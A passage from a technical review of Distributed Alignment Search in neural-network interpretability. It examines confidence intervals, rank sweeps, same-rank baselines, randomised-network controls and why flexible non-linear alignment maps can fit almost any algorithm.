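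The remedy is to resample related pairs together. Tanyel and Ayvaz treat each pair and its mirror as one cluster. They draw clusters at random with replacement until they have as many as before, recompute the average effect, and repeat this 2,000 times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting averages. They keep only tasks with at least 20 clusters, since too few clusters give a poor estimate of the variation.

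RAVEL needs a further step because one city can appear in many pairs, sometimes with one partner and sometimes with another. Putting all connected pairs into a single cluster could leave almost nothing to resample. Tanyel and Ayvaz instead use a two-way formula:

variance = V_A + V_B − V_AB

V_A and V_B are the variances with pairs grouped by the first and by the second entity. V_AB is the variance with pairs grouped by the combination of both, and subtracting it avoids counting the same variation twice. The resulting intervals can be wide, as in one task on the colours of objects where the test pairs involved only three entities. The estimated effect of a learned subspace was 1.94 times the full effect of the input, but the lower end of the interval was 0.67, so the true ratio could be 1 or less.

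In many other tasks, the pairs shared sentences. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated their analysis with pairs that shared a sentence grouped into one cluster, wherever at least 20 clusters remained. In every reanalysed case where DAS had exceeded the full effect, it still did. Their main result was large enough to hold with wider intervals, but a difference of a few percentage points in IIA might not be.

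### Three sources of variation

An error bar may show how much results vary with the search seed, the sample of test pairs or the seed used to train the network. A narrow error bar for one of these does not imply a narrow one for the others.

| Source | Seed of the search | Sample of pairs | Seed of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues | Three runs, best reported | No interval | Same network in all equality runs |
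| Arora and colleagues | One run | No interval | One network per size |
| Ming | Three runs, best kept | No interval | Fine-tuning probably repeated |
| Sutter and colleagues | Five or ten runs, mean or maximum | No separate interval | Five versions of Pythia-410m for IOI |
| Tanyel and Ayvaz | Three runs, averaged | Clustered intervals | One network per model |

When the search looks for a single direction, different starting points often lead to similar results. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments on the last state before the output, the directions from three starting points had a median cosine similarity of 0.979 after one pass through the training pairs. One exception was a sentiment task in Pythia-160m, where the three runs reached 1.47, 1.38 and 0.15 times the full effect. Their mean is 1.00, which is not close to any of the three scores. After ten passes, DAS reached 2.10, so the weak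 run had probably not finished training. Reports should list all three scores because a mean or a maximum can hide such a failure.

The task F1 differs slightly between Ming's three seeds, which suggests that Ming fine-tuned BERT again for each one. If so, the range from 0.872 to 0.952 reflects differences between the fine-tuned networks as well as between the searches, though all three networks would still start from the same pretrained weights.

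The training seed matters for the claim that networks trained on a task generally learn a certain algorithm, but not for a claim about one particular network, such as a released language model. Testing different models, as Tanyel and Ayvaz did with 14, is not a substitute for training the same network with several seeds, because different models also vary in size, architecture and training data.

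Among these works, Sutter and colleagues' IOI experiment varies the network's seed most clearly. It succeeded with four of five seeds, which is compatible with a success rate anywhere between about 28% and 99%. The one failure may be due to the map rather than the network. If several searches were run on each network, and all of them failed on one network but succeeded on the others, the network would be the more likely cause.

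## Varying the rank of the subspace

In standard DAS, the researcher fixes the rank before the search. Swapping a larger subspace copies more of the source state, so a high IIA may come from the size of the swap. A rank sweep checks this by repeating the search at several ranks with the same site, pairs and training schedule.

The conjunction network has only two hidden dimensions, so the scores given earlier cover every possible rank. The score is 12 of the 16 pairs at rank 0, where nothing is swapped, all 16 at rank 1, and 12 at rank 2, where the swap copies the whole state. One dimension is enough for V1, and the other must keep its value from the base run because it holds V2.

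### Reading the curve

The most favourable curve reaches the network's own accuracy at a low rank and stays level as the rank increases. In that case, a few dimensions are enough for the swap to work, and the rest of the state still comes from the base.

A steady rise in IIA with rank is harder to interpret. The network may spread the variable over many directions, but each increase in rank also gives the search more free parameters, which it may use to memorise training pairs. Plotting IIA for both training and held-out pairs helps separate these explanations, because memorisation should widen the gap between the two curves as the rank grows.

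If the score is high only near full rank, the swap may be mostly copying the source state. A copy scores well only if the counterfactual label is the source's own answer, as in CausalGym. In hierarchical equality, a full-rank swap meant to transfer only the left equality also transfers the right one. The right equality differs between base and source in half of the pairs, so IIA at full rank is 0.50. On such a task, IIA for a correctly located variable must rise at a lower rank and fall again by full rank.

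A smaller subspace also copies the whole state if it contains every difference between base and source states. CausalGym's 400 training examples for a task are 200 pairs and their mirror images. A pair's difference is the negative of its mirror image's, so the 400 differences span at most 200 dimensions. A 200-dimensional subspace can therefore copy the whole source state in every example, even in a model with 4,096 dimensions. CausalGym searches for only one direction, so this does not affect its scores, but it would affect a rank sweep on its data. A useful number to report at each rank is the share of the squared length of h_s − h_b that lies inside the subspace. A share close to 1 means that the swap copies nearly the whole source state.

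### How much freedom the search has

As used earlier, a k-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional space has k(n − k) free parameters. Specifying k vectors takes nk numbers. Requiring the vectors to have unit length and be orthogonal removes k(k + 1)/2 of these. Rotating the vectors within their subspace doesn't change the swap, which removes another k(k − 1)/2. This leaves nk − k² = k(n − k).

With two variables, the second subspace has to be perpendicular to the first, which adds k(n − 2k). For BERT's 768 dimensions, this gives:

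| Rank per variable | Free parameters, one variable | Free parameters, two variables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 767 | 1,533 |
| 64 | 45,056 | 86,016 |
| 128 | 81,920 | 147,456 |
| 256 | 131,072 | 196,608 |

Geiger and colleagues trained the two-variable model of MoNLI on 24,000 pairs. At rank 256 there are about eight free parameters for every pair, while at rank 1 there would be almost 16 pairs for every parameter. These ratios show at which ranks memorisation is a serious possibility, but the number of parameters doesn't equal the number of labels the search can memorise, because the subspace affects the output only through the frozen network.

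For a single variable, the freedom to choose a subspace is greatest when the rank is half the number of dimensions, and it declines above that. With 768 dimensions, for example, choosing 767 to swap is the same as choosing one to keep. A non-linear alignment map can also add freedom without changing the rank.

### The sweeps in the original experiments

In their table captions, Geiger and colleagues define intervention size as the number of dimensions for each variable. A size of 8 for both equalities therefore uses all 16 dimensions of the layer, and a size of 256 in MoNLI uses 512 of BERT's 768. The table shows some of their results, all measured on training pairs.

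| Variables and layer | Ranks per variable | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Both equalities, 16 units, layer 1 | 1, 2, 8 | 0.88, 0.97, 1.00 |
| Both equalities, 16 units, layer 2 | 1, 2, 8 | 0.51, 0.54, 0.57 |
| Left equality only, 16 units, layer 1 | 1, 2, 8 | 0.85, 0.85, 0.90 |
| First object, 16 units, layer 1 | 1, 2, 8 | 0.51, 0.50, 0.52 |
| Both equalities, 32 units, layer 1 | 2, 4, 16 | 0.93, 0.97, 0.99 |
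| Negation and word relation, BERT layer 7 | 64, 128, 256 | 0.65, 0.65, 0.67 |
| Negation and word relation, BERT layer 9 | 64, 128, 256 | 0.96, 0.99, 1.00 |
| Negation and word relation, BERT layer 11 | 64, 128, 256 | 0.91, 0.92, 0.86 |
| Word relation only, BERT layer 9 | 64, 128, 256 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Word identity, BERT layer 9 | 64, 128, 256 | 0.94, 0.93, 0.96 |

In layer 1 of the equality network, one dimension per variable gives a score of 0.88. The rise to 1.00 with more dimensions is unlikely to be memorisation, because the training pairs far outnumber the free parameters. The first-object model stays near 0.50 at every rank, so extra dimensions do not improve the score of every hypothesis. They also do not make up for a poor choice of layer, as the scores in layer 2 of this network and layer 7 of BERT show.

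A curve also depends on how well the search worked. At rank 8, the alignment with both equalities contains a subspace for the left equality that works almost perfectly. The search for the left equality alone could have found that subspace in the same network, but it reached only 0.90. The drop in layer 11 of BERT, from 0.92 to 0.86, may have a similar cause, or the additional dimensions may have carried information that should have come from the base input.

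The lowest rank in the MoNLI sweep is too high to show how many dimensions the word relation needs. At layer 9, IIA is already 1.00 at rank 64, although the word relation has only two values. A rank of 1 or 2 would have been a stricter test, with far fewer free parameters.

Geiger and colleagues used a second search to find the two word-identity subspaces mentioned earlier. They froze the first rotation, trained another one within the subspace it had found, and swapped half of the dimensions to transfer the identity of one word. This gave an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. The same procedure on the left equality, looking for the first object, gave 0.50 to 0.51. A yes-or-no relation may take up so many dimensions in BERT because the subspace stores two words. An ordinary sweep would not reveal the two smaller subspaces, because it tests only whether the subspace is large enough for the relation.

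### Whole layers and learned ranks

Whether a rank is large also depends on the size of the site. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* tests ranks of 64, 128 and 256 in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, and finds stable results across the three. The site is a whole layer at all six tokens, or 4,608 numbers, so rank 256 is less than 6% of that. A subspace of rank 256 still has about 1.1 million free parameters, compared with 256,000 training examples.

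The researchers fine-tuned the model to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Each of their high-level models stores one of the numbers, the sum of two, or the sum of all three. In the middle layers, the high-level models that store the sum of two numbers reach only intermediate scores. Results hardly change between rank 64 and rank 256, so these scores are probably not caused by the subspace having too few dimensions.

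The model that stores the total has a perfect IIA in every layer at rank 256. But in the first four layers, each number can be swapped separately, which suggests that the network has not yet added them up. The total scores well there because its counterfactual label is the source's own answer, so a subspace that copies all three numbers gives the right output without containing their sum. The researchers therefore treat this model as trivial. Lower ranks might separate the layers better, since early layers would have to transfer three numbers and late layers only one. The team also trained two of its models at ranks 4 to 32, which brought the sweep to 312 searches for one small network and one task.

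Boundless DAS, the variant that Wu and colleagues used on Alpaca, avoids this cost by learning the rank. It places two movable boundaries, b₁ and b₂, along the rotated coordinates and gives coordinate i the weight

m_i = sigmoid((i − b₁)/β) × sigmoid((b₂ − i)/β)

The sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so m_i is close to 1 between the boundaries and close to 0 outside them. The swapped state takes a share m_i of coordinate i from the source and the rest from the base. β starts at 50, which makes the edges gradual enough for gradient descent to move the boundaries. It falls to 0.1 during training, and for the final evaluation each m_i becomes 0 or 1.

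Wu and colleagues sampled 100 runs. In some, the boundaries closed completely, so nothing was swapped, which they interpret as finding no significant causal role at that site. In the others, each variable ended up with 5% to 10% of the space, or about 200 to 410 of 4,096 dimensions, and IIA remained stable as the subspace shrank. A single run thus tests much of what a sweep from high to low rank would.

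The learned rank may not be the smallest one that works, because the loss is only the cross-entropy, with no penalty for size. Even at this rank, each variable has 0.8 to 1.5 million free parameters for 20,000 training pairs, so the separate test set and the changed prompts described earlier are better evidence against memorisation in Alpaca than the modest rank.

### Baselines with the same rank

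Swapping a random subspace also copies part of the difference between the base and source states. On average, a random k-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional state contains k/n of the squared length of this difference. If the output responds in proportion to the change in the state, the swap also has on average k/n of the effect of copying the whole state. In BERT, this fraction is 1/768 for one direction and a third for 256 dimensions. A random baseline must therefore have the same rank as the subspace that DAS found.

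Wu and colleagues made this comparison by keeping the learned boundaries and replacing the trained rotation with a random one. At layer 10, at the token position where the two price checks align well, IIA fell from 0.83 to 0.53, so the size of the subspace does not explain the higher score. For the two high-level models that fit Alpaca poorly, a random rotation gave about 0.60 at the same place.

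CausalGym compares several methods at rank 1. The table gives each method's log odds ratio, averaged over the tasks, as a range across nine Pythia models.

| Method | How it chooses the direction | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Random | By chance | 0.01–0.05 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Difference between class averages, adjusted for spread within classes | 0.08–0.37 |
| Principal component analysis | Largest variation among the states | 0.48–2.15 |
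| Difference in means | Difference between class averages | 1.04–3.22 |
| Linear probe | Best prediction of the class from the state | 1.16–3.72 |
| DAS | Effect of the swap on the output | 3.94–10.74 |

The first principal component is found without labels, yet it has far more effect than a random direction, so some of a swap's effect comes from moving the state along a direction in which it varies a lot. DAS has roughly five to eight times the effect of this component, but it is also the only method in the table that fits its direction to the model's output. Comparing methods at equal rank removes any advantage from using a larger subspace, but DAS still has the advantage of optimising the score directly.

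A third baseline restricts the search to the network's own units. Geiger and colleagues converted the learned rotation into an assignment of units to variables. They matched the matrix entry with the largest absolute value to its unit, deleted that row and column, and repeated this until every unit was assigned. With both equalities in layer 1, IIA fell from 1.00 to 0.73. In MoNLI it fell to between 0.47 and 0.51, so the rotation accounts for nearly all of the gain over chance there.

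The brute-force search over blocks of neighbouring units scored 0.60, worse than the converted rotation, although both methods assign whole units. The order of units in such a layer is arbitrary, so units that belong together need not be neighbours. There are only 12,870 ways to divide 16 units into two groups of eight. Searching all of them would have taken under four hours at the reported speed of about one second per candidate, and would have given a fairer baseline. For the layer with 32 units, there are about 600 million ways to divide the units into two equal groups.

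The preprint's brute-force scores for MoNLI are unreliable because all nine are identical to those for hierarchical equality, which is a different task on a different network. The text quotes the 0.60 for hierarchical equality, so the error is probably in the MoNLI row. Readers who need the MoNLI baseline can check the published proceedings before using it. The search on BERT also considered only five starting points for its blocks.

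### Ranks 1 to 64 at the last state

Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS at ranks 1, 2, 4, 16 and 64 on the last state before the output, in all 14 of their models. They also derived a limit on how much a larger rank can add. It uses a matrix that combines how the state changes between base and source with how strongly the output responds to each change. If λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, λ₂ the next largest and so on, then

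average effect at rank k ≤ λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_k

The limit is a first-order result, so it assumes that the output changes in proportion to small changes in the state. DAS was not significantly above the limit in any of 41,286 tests on the 13 models that do not cap their output scores. It often exceeded the limit in Gemma-2-9B, which does cap them.

Suppose, for example, that the largest eigenvalue is 3, the smallest is −2 and all others are zero, in units of the effect of replacing the whole input. Swapping one direction can then have an effect of up to 3. Adding directions cannot raise this limit, so the sweep would show a flat plateau at 3 from rank 1 to one below full rank. At full rank, the swap must also include the direction with eigenvalue −2, and the effect is exactly 1.

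Tasks with only two possible answers nearly fit this pattern. In the 13 uncapped models, the median effect of DAS at rank 64 was 0.97 to 1.00 times its effect at rank 1. This supports Arora and colleagues' decision to use one direction for such tasks. However, the surplus over the full effect persisted at higher ranks. A swap that copied everything except one learned direction still exceeded the full effect in 1,129 of 1,149 cases. A swap at nearly full rank is therefore not always close to a full copy, because the search can leave out the direction that would have reduced the effect.

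The results differ for the IOI task with twenty names. At rank 1, DAS reached a median of 0.15 to 0.23 times the full effect, depending on the model, and the best direction stayed below the full effect in every model. At rank 16, DAS reached 1.13 to 1.60 times the full effect and exceeded it in every case. An experiment that tested only rank 1 would have missed this surplus.

One direction is not enough because different pairs of names need different changes to the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz give a small example in which the states of two input pairs change along perpendicular directions, and each direction affects only its own pair's answer. The best single direction produces half of the full effect, and two directions produce all of it.

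A higher rank does not always help when a task has more than two possible answers. In 21 other such tasks per model, the limit calculated from the test pairs rose by a median of 0.36 to 1.74 times the full effect between ranks 1 and 16, but the measured effect of DAS changed by no more than 0.02. DAS evidently could not learn from the training pairs the directions that would have helped on the test pairs.

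All these results come from the last state, after which the model applies only a final normalisation and the output weights. Earlier layers may behave differently, as in the equality network, where adding a second dimension improved the results for a variable with two values.

### Low rank and actual use

A subspace can be small without being part of the network's ordinary computation. In the three-unit network described earlier, two rank-1 swaps score perfectly. One swaps the third unit, which the network uses, and the other swaps along the direction that works through the inactive second unit. Higher ranks, up to a copy of the whole state, can also score perfectly, so the sweep would look the same whichever direction the search had found at rank 1.

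A network may use a variable even if the search needs a high-rank subspace to capture it. A variable with twenty values, for example, may take many dimensions to store, and a search limited to one of them would miss most of the variable's effect.

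## Repeating the search on untrained and randomised networks

Held-out pairs, repeated runs and rank sweeps all test the search on the trained network. Another control runs the same search on a network that cannot do the task. This network has no mechanism for the task, so any score above the floor must come from the search. If DAS reaches an IIA of 0.95 on the trained network and 0.90 on the same architecture with random weights, training the network contributed little to the result.

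In a network with random weights, the state still depends on the input, and the output still depends on the state. Different inputs almost always lead to different states, so the state still contains, in some form, the information needed to compute the variable. But the network has not learned to connect this information to the right answer. Running the search on this network as a control measures how far the search can make that connection itself by choosing which part of the state to swap.

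Researchers used the same idea earlier on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered for a network's answer. As *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* recounts, Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that one method, Guided BackProp, produced the same maps after they randomised a network's upper layers, so the maps could not explain what those layers had learned.

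### Random networks of increasing width

Geiger and colleagues ran this test on hierarchical equality. They took feed-forward networks with random weights, which had 50% accuracy on the task, and trained the rotation as usual. They varied the size of the hidden layer but kept the input at 16 numbers, four for each object. They expected a larger layer to contain more random structure for the search to use.

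In small networks, the search could not raise IIA at all, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Ming reports a score of 0.64 for a layer of 4,096 units, 256 times as wide as the input. That is 28% of the way from the floor of 0.50 to a perfect score.

Geiger and colleagues conclude that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviours from random structure. This is a fair conclusion for small networks like those in their main experiment, because a random network of that size could not match their perfect alignments. It is less convincing for the widest network, where the search moved the behaviour towards the algorithm even though the network had learned nothing.

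One way width can help the search is by adding free parameters. If each equality received half of the layer, as at the highest rank in the main experiment, the search would have 64 free parameters with 16 units and 4.2 million with 4,096 units. The main experiment used 640,000 training pairs, less than a sixth of 4.2 million, so the wider search could memorise them.

The search could also succeed on an untrained network in a way that works on new inputs. Each unit in a random layer computes a fixed weighted sum of its inputs and sets negative results to zero. With thousands of such units, some weighted sum of their outputs is likely to approximate whether two objects are equal, even though no single unit represents this. A rotation can then pick out the direction of that sum.

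Experiments without DAS show how well a search can perform on random weights. Ramanujan (2020), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network*, searched for accurate subnetworks in a random-weight image classifier without changing any weights. One subnetwork matched the accuracy of a trained ResNet-34, a standard image model. The accuracy of such subnetworks came closer to that of trained networks as the random network grew wider and deeper.

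*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* describes a similar result for the architecture behind language models. The researchers trained only the layers that turn tokens into numbers and numbers back into tokens, and left everything between them random. The networks learned arithmetic and memorisation tasks, and performed best when the computation fitted into a subspace much smaller than the network's state. A true-or-false variable in a 4,096-dimensional state may be such a case. DAS has less freedom than these methods, because it can only copy values that occur in a source run, but the results suggest that a wide random network may still score above the floor.

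### A random version of LLaMA-7B

Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on the first layer of a LLaMA-7B model with random weights. This model has the same architecture as Alpaca, which is a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7B. It answered almost none of the price questions correctly, since it could produce any token, not only "yes" or "no". The alignments had an IIA between 0% and 69%, depending on the token position.

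The search reached an IIA of 69% on a network with near-zero accuracy, but always giving the most frequent label would score 66%. Wu and colleagues found that, where IIA was close to this baseline, the swap shifted probability towards "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between the two. They could also find a subspace that shifted it towards "dog" and "give". The search had mostly learned to make the network output certain words, and anything beyond that added at most 3 points.

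The difference between the random network and Alpaca became much clearer when the prompts changed. Alpaca's best alignments had an IIA of 0.95 with a new price range, 0.83 with irrelevant text before the instruction, and 0.83 with "True" and "False" as the answers, all within 0.01 of the model's own accuracy on those prompts. On the random network, IIA fell to 0 in all of Wu and colleagues' robustness checks. A subspace that forces "yes" will fail when the answer should be "True". The failure with new prices or added text is more informative, because an IIA of 0 means that the swap no longer produced the correct "yes" or "no" even by chance.

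Wu and colleagues also applied the alignment to a second LLaMA-7B with different random weights, where IIA again fell to 0%. They take this as further evidence that the structure arose by chance. This evidence is weak because the axes of a network's state have no shared meaning across random seeds. A rotation that isolates a real variable in one trained network would probably also fail in a network trained from another seed.

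The experiment covers one layer, whereas the search on Alpaca covered seven and found its clearest alignment for the price checks at layer 10. Wu and colleagues suspect that very large models are more prone to chance alignments, so deeper layers of the random model would have been worth testing too.

### Randomising BERT from the top down

*Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* tests MoNLI on a random network, which Geiger and colleagues did not do. Ming drew all of BERT's weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, the value normally used to initialise BERT. IIA at layer 9 was 0.360 for rank 64, 0.385 for rank 128 and 0.393 for rank 256. The trained network reached 0.952 at rank 256.

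Ming then randomised the trained network step by step, starting with the classifier that produces the answer and continuing down through the layers, numbered 0 to 11. At each step, DAS searched for a new rotation at layer 9.

| Parts with random weights | Task F1 | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.952 |
| Classifier | 0.760 | 0.947 |
| Classifier and layer 11 | 0.333 | 0.682 |
| Classifier and layers 10–11 | 0.333 | 0.699 |
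| Classifier and layers 9–11 | 0.333 | 0.551 |
| Classifier and layers 8–11 | 0.333 | 0.517 |
| Classifier and layers 7–11 | 0.333 | 0.350 |
| Classifier, layers 7–11 and more, up to the whole network | 0.333 | 0.328–0.416 |

The lowest scores are consistent with Ming's IIA being a macro-F1, because a network that always gives the same answer would then score about 0.33 on balanced data. Its exact score would be p/(1 + p), where p is the share of test pairs whose label matches that answer. The lowest score, 0.328, corresponds to p = 0.488, or almost balanced data.

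Ming considers the test passed because IIA falls as random weights replace the learned ones. The overall fall is large but not monotonic, contrary to Ming's description. IIA rises from 0.682 to 0.699 when layer 10 is randomised, and it returns to 0.416 after layer 2 is randomised.

The rows near the top are less reassuring. With a random classifier and random layers 10 and 11, no trained layer remains between the site and the output. The network can no longer do the task, since its F1 is the same as that of a constant answer, but DAS still reaches 0.699. That is 59% of the way from a constant answer's score to the DAS score on the trained network. If Ming's scores are plain accuracies with a floor of 0.50, the figure is still 44%.

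In this row, the state at layer 9 comes from trained layers. It presumably still contains the word relation and the negation, but the random layers after it don't use them in any sensible way. DAS can evidently find parts of the state whose effect on the output happens to have the right sign. A score of 0.7 can therefore occur in a network that encodes a variable but doesn't use it for the task. The fully random network does not show this, because its state at layer 9 is untrained too.

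A cascade from the bottom up would instead randomise the layers before the site and leave the later ones intact, so the network would keep the mechanism that reads the variable but lose the one that computes it. Comparing the two cascades would show whether a high IIA depends more on how the variable is encoded or on how it is used.

### Why an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm

All the searches described so far in this section used linear maps. The definition of causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, also allows non-linear ones, provided that they are invertible. Sutter and colleagues prove that without a restriction on the map, the definition excludes almost nothing. For any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions, some alignment map makes the network match the algorithm under every swap between inputs. The conditions are:

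1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them. This holds for text and for digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different states in every layer, so the network loses no information about its input.
3. Every layer has states that lead to each possible output.
4. The network's units can be divided up in a way that follows the order in which the algorithm computes its variables.
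5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer meets the second condition at initialisation with probability 1 if its weights and states are exact real numbers. Computers round these numbers, so in practice the condition holds only approximately. The third condition may fail in theory for models with very large vocabularies, but existing language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

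A lookup table illustrates why such a map can exist. Take the conjunction network, with its four inputs, and suppose that the map gives each state a code of two parts:

| Input | Code |
|---|---|
| [0, 0] | (1, 1) |
| [0, 1] | (2, 2) |
| [1, 0] | (3, 3) |
| [1, 1] | (4, 4) |

Let the first part stand for the variable V1. With base [0, 1] and source [1, 1], the swap turns the code (2, 2) into (4, 2). No ordinary input has this code, so the map can translate it back into any unused state, including one whose output is true. If the algorithm predicted "false" for this pair, the map could send (4, 2) to a state whose output is false instead. The same holds for the other 11 mixed codes. The first part of the code only identifies the source, so it never has to represent V1.

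In the example, the first three conditions ensure that the inputs can be listed, that every input has its own state and therefore its own code, and that a state with the required output is always available. The fourth matters when an algorithm computes several variables one after another. The fifth applies to pairs with the same base and source. Their codes don't change, so an invertible map returns the original state and the network has to give the right answer by itself.

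These identical pairs make up a very small part of the total. If a network has n inputs and answers a share a of them correctly, a lookup table of this kind fails only on identical pairs, and the best possible score is

IIA = 1 − (1 − a)/n

With 1,000 inputs and an accuracy of 50%, this is 0.9995. The theorem applies only to networks that solve the task, so it does not cover untrained ones. But the example shows why a sufficiently flexible map could score almost perfectly on them too.

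Sutter and colleagues call their construction a form of extreme overfitting, because it needs complete knowledge of the states and of the network's response to them. They therefore tested whether gradient descent can find such a map from a limited number of pairs, and whether the map works on new inputs.

### Non-linear maps on untrained networks

The experiments used reversible residual networks as alignment maps. Such a map splits the state into two halves, x1 and x2, and computes

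y1 = x1 + F(x2)

y2 = x2 + G(y1)

The search trains two small neural networks, F and G. The map is invertible even though F and G are not, because subtraction recovers the original state, with x2 = y2 − G(y1) and x1 = y1 − F(x2). Stacking more of these layers, or making F and G larger, makes the map more flexible.

On hierarchical equality, the score of over 80% on untrained networks came from the most flexible map, with 8 of the 16 dimensions swapped for each equality. Geiger and colleagues had used a rotation on small random networks and seen no gain, so the choice of map alone can change the outcome of the control. As the network learned the task, simpler maps also reached higher scores.

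The flexible maps also removed a difference between layers. With linear maps, the alignments for the two equalities became much worse by the third layer of the trained network, which suggests where the network holds these variables. A ten-layer non-linear map scored close to 100% in all three of the network's layers. The map could apparently recover the equalities from what the later layers retained, so researchers could no longer use IIA to locate them.

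For IOI, Sutter and colleagues aligned the name-order algorithm with the middle layer of four Pythia models, ranging from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Before training, they found perfect alignments in all four. The two smallest models never learned the task, and their IIA was lower after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models' states became concentrated in a few directions late in training, which made the information harder for the map to extract.

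They also followed Pythia-410m through training. The model began to acquire the task at around step 3,000.

| Alignment map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Near-perfect at every step, including initialisation |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Similar in part, with a clear dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Linear | Follows task accuracy and approaches a perfect score only at the end |

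The dip at step 1,000 may occur because the model at that stage mainly predicts frequent words and ignores the context, so a swap would have little effect on its outputs. The eight-layer map succeeded even then, so its score can't be used to tell when the model learned the task.

Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should play a central part in causal abstraction analysis, because the perfect alignment on the untrained model disappeared with new names. But generalisation isn't sufficient, since the flexible maps for hierarchical equality also worked on new random vectors.

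### Scores above the network's own accuracy

Linear maps may not be safe, despite the last row of the table. Sutter and colleagues say they are inclined to think they are, but cannot justify this formally. One reason for doubt is that linear maps sometimes score above the network's own accuracy, as described earlier.

Linear IIA and accuracy may agree partly because both depend on the model answering with a name. Until Pythia-410m learns to continue these sentences with a name, no small change to its state is likely to make a particular name the top answer. IIA would then be low even if the model already represented the order of the names. It would rise once the model started to produce names, whether or not the subspace held the right variable.

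In Ming's cascade, the trained rotation clearly outperformed the network. With a random classifier, the task F1 was 0.760, but IIA was 0.947. Ming concludes that the causal structure lies in the representations and not in the classifier. The rotation was trained to produce correct answers through the random classifier, so it also seems to have made up for some of the classifier's errors. If so, 0.947 overstates how well this network follows the algorithm.

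A high IIA on questions that a network gets wrong may reflect a real mechanism rather than a fault in the search. Wu and colleagues evaluated their alignment on 1,000 examples that Alpaca had answered incorrectly, and the best IIA was still 0.71. The pattern of IIA across layers and tokens correlated at 0.84 with the pattern in the main experiment. They suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism for these questions and narrowly misses the right answer. This is plausible because Alpaca answers 85% of questions in this task correctly, but there is no comparable reason to expect a mechanism in an untrained network.

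### Why the results differ

The scores on untrained networks range from the floor to perfect.

| Test | Map | Untrained IIA | Constant answer | Trained IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues, equality, small layer | Linear | About 0.50 | 0.50 | Up to 1.00 |
| Geiger and colleagues, equality, 4,096 units | Linear | 0.64 | 0.50 | – |
| Wu and colleagues, price task | Linear, learned rank | 0–0.69 | 0.66 | 0.86–0.90 |
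| Ming, MoNLI | Linear | 0.36–0.39 | 0.33 as macro-F1 | 0.95 |
| Sutter and colleagues, equality, 16 units | Non-linear | Over 0.80 | 0.50 | Near 1.00 |
| Sutter and colleagues, IOI | Non-linear | Perfect | Near 0 | Near-perfect in the larger models |

The type of map explains most of the range. A linear swap from a single source cannot move the base state further than the distance between the base state and the source state, because a projection never lengthens a vector:

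‖P Pᵀ (h_s − h_b)‖ ≤ ‖h_s − h_b‖

If an untrained network gives nearly the same state for every input, a linear swap can hardly change its output. A non-linear map can change the output more, because it can spread nearby states apart in its own coordinates, exchange some of the values, and map the result back to a state far from both originals.

This may be why random BERT stayed near the floor. Its answer comes from the classification token, which is the same in every sentence. Before training, attention probably spreads almost evenly over the sentence, so replacing one word changes this token's state only slightly. In principle, the state still contains information about the word, but an orthogonal map cannot amplify that information.

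Width explains the increase among linear maps on hierarchical equality, but the same number of dimensions can be large relative to one network's input and small relative to another's. Ming argues that BERT's 768 dimensions and a rank of 256 are a more favourable ratio than the one at which Geiger and colleagues measured 0.64. The two ratios are not comparable, because Ming divides the size of the state by the size of the subspace, while Geiger and colleagues divide it by the size of the input. A BERT input of 20 tokens enters the network as 20 × 768 = 15,360 numbers, while the classification token's state has only 768. Relative to its input, random BERT's state is therefore closer in size to those of the small networks in Geiger and colleagues' test than to that of the network with 4,096 units.

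The measure also matters, because the log odds ratio that Arora and colleagues use to score DAS can be well above zero even if the swap never changes the top answer. Suppose the state has two dimensions, the source state minus the base state is (1, 0), and only the second dimension affects the log odds, with a weight of 1. Copying the whole source state then doesn't change the log odds. Swapping only the component along (1, 1)/√2 moves the state by (0.5, 0.5), which raises the log odds by 0.5.

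In a large random network, the direction in which two inputs differ and the direction to which the output responds are usually almost perpendicular, as in this example. A search can always find a direction between them that has a positive effect on that pair. For the average over many pairs to be positive, the direction must work for most of them, which is easier if the pairs all differ in the same grammatical feature. A positive log odds ratio on an untrained model is therefore expected, and Sutter and colleagues name CausalGym among the works in which a causal method scored above chance on random models.

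Arora and colleagues applied DAS to copies of Pythia-1b saved at different points in its training. They studied words such as "ever" and filler-gap dependencies, in which a word such as "what" fills a gap later in the sentence. They conclude that the model learns the mechanisms in distinct stages early in training. The evidence for a stage is a rise above the initial copy's score, because zero is too low a baseline. DAS also has a large effect on fully trained models that have little ability at the task. The smallest Pythia model chooses the right continuation in only 62% of cases, where chance is 50%, yet DAS has an average log odds ratio of 3.94, which means it multiplies the odds by about 50.

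### Choosing the random network

The simplest baseline is the network with its initial weights. Pythia's initial weights are available as a checkpoint, but for other models researchers have to draw new weights at the same scale. Either way, one random network is only a single draw, so estimating how high alignment can get by chance requires several networks, each searched with as many seeds as the trained one.

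Using initial weights also removes the effects of training on the size and spread of the states. If the search fails on such a network, the reason may be that its states are almost identical across inputs, as seems likely for BERT. Shuffling the entries within each trained weight matrix is a useful additional test because it keeps the exact weight values, including unusually large ones, but destroys their arrangement. The shuffled network's states may still vary less than the trained network's, so the average distance between base and source states is worth reporting for both networks.

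A stricter baseline than an untrained network is the last checkpoint before the language model learns the task, which for Pythia-410m on IOI would be shortly before step 3,000. This checkpoint already has some general knowledge of words and sentences. If DAS scores well on a model that has learned the task but not on this checkpoint, general language ability is a less likely explanation for the high score. A high score on the checkpoint itself is harder to interpret, because the model may compute the variable before it can use it to answer, so this baseline complements the untrained network.

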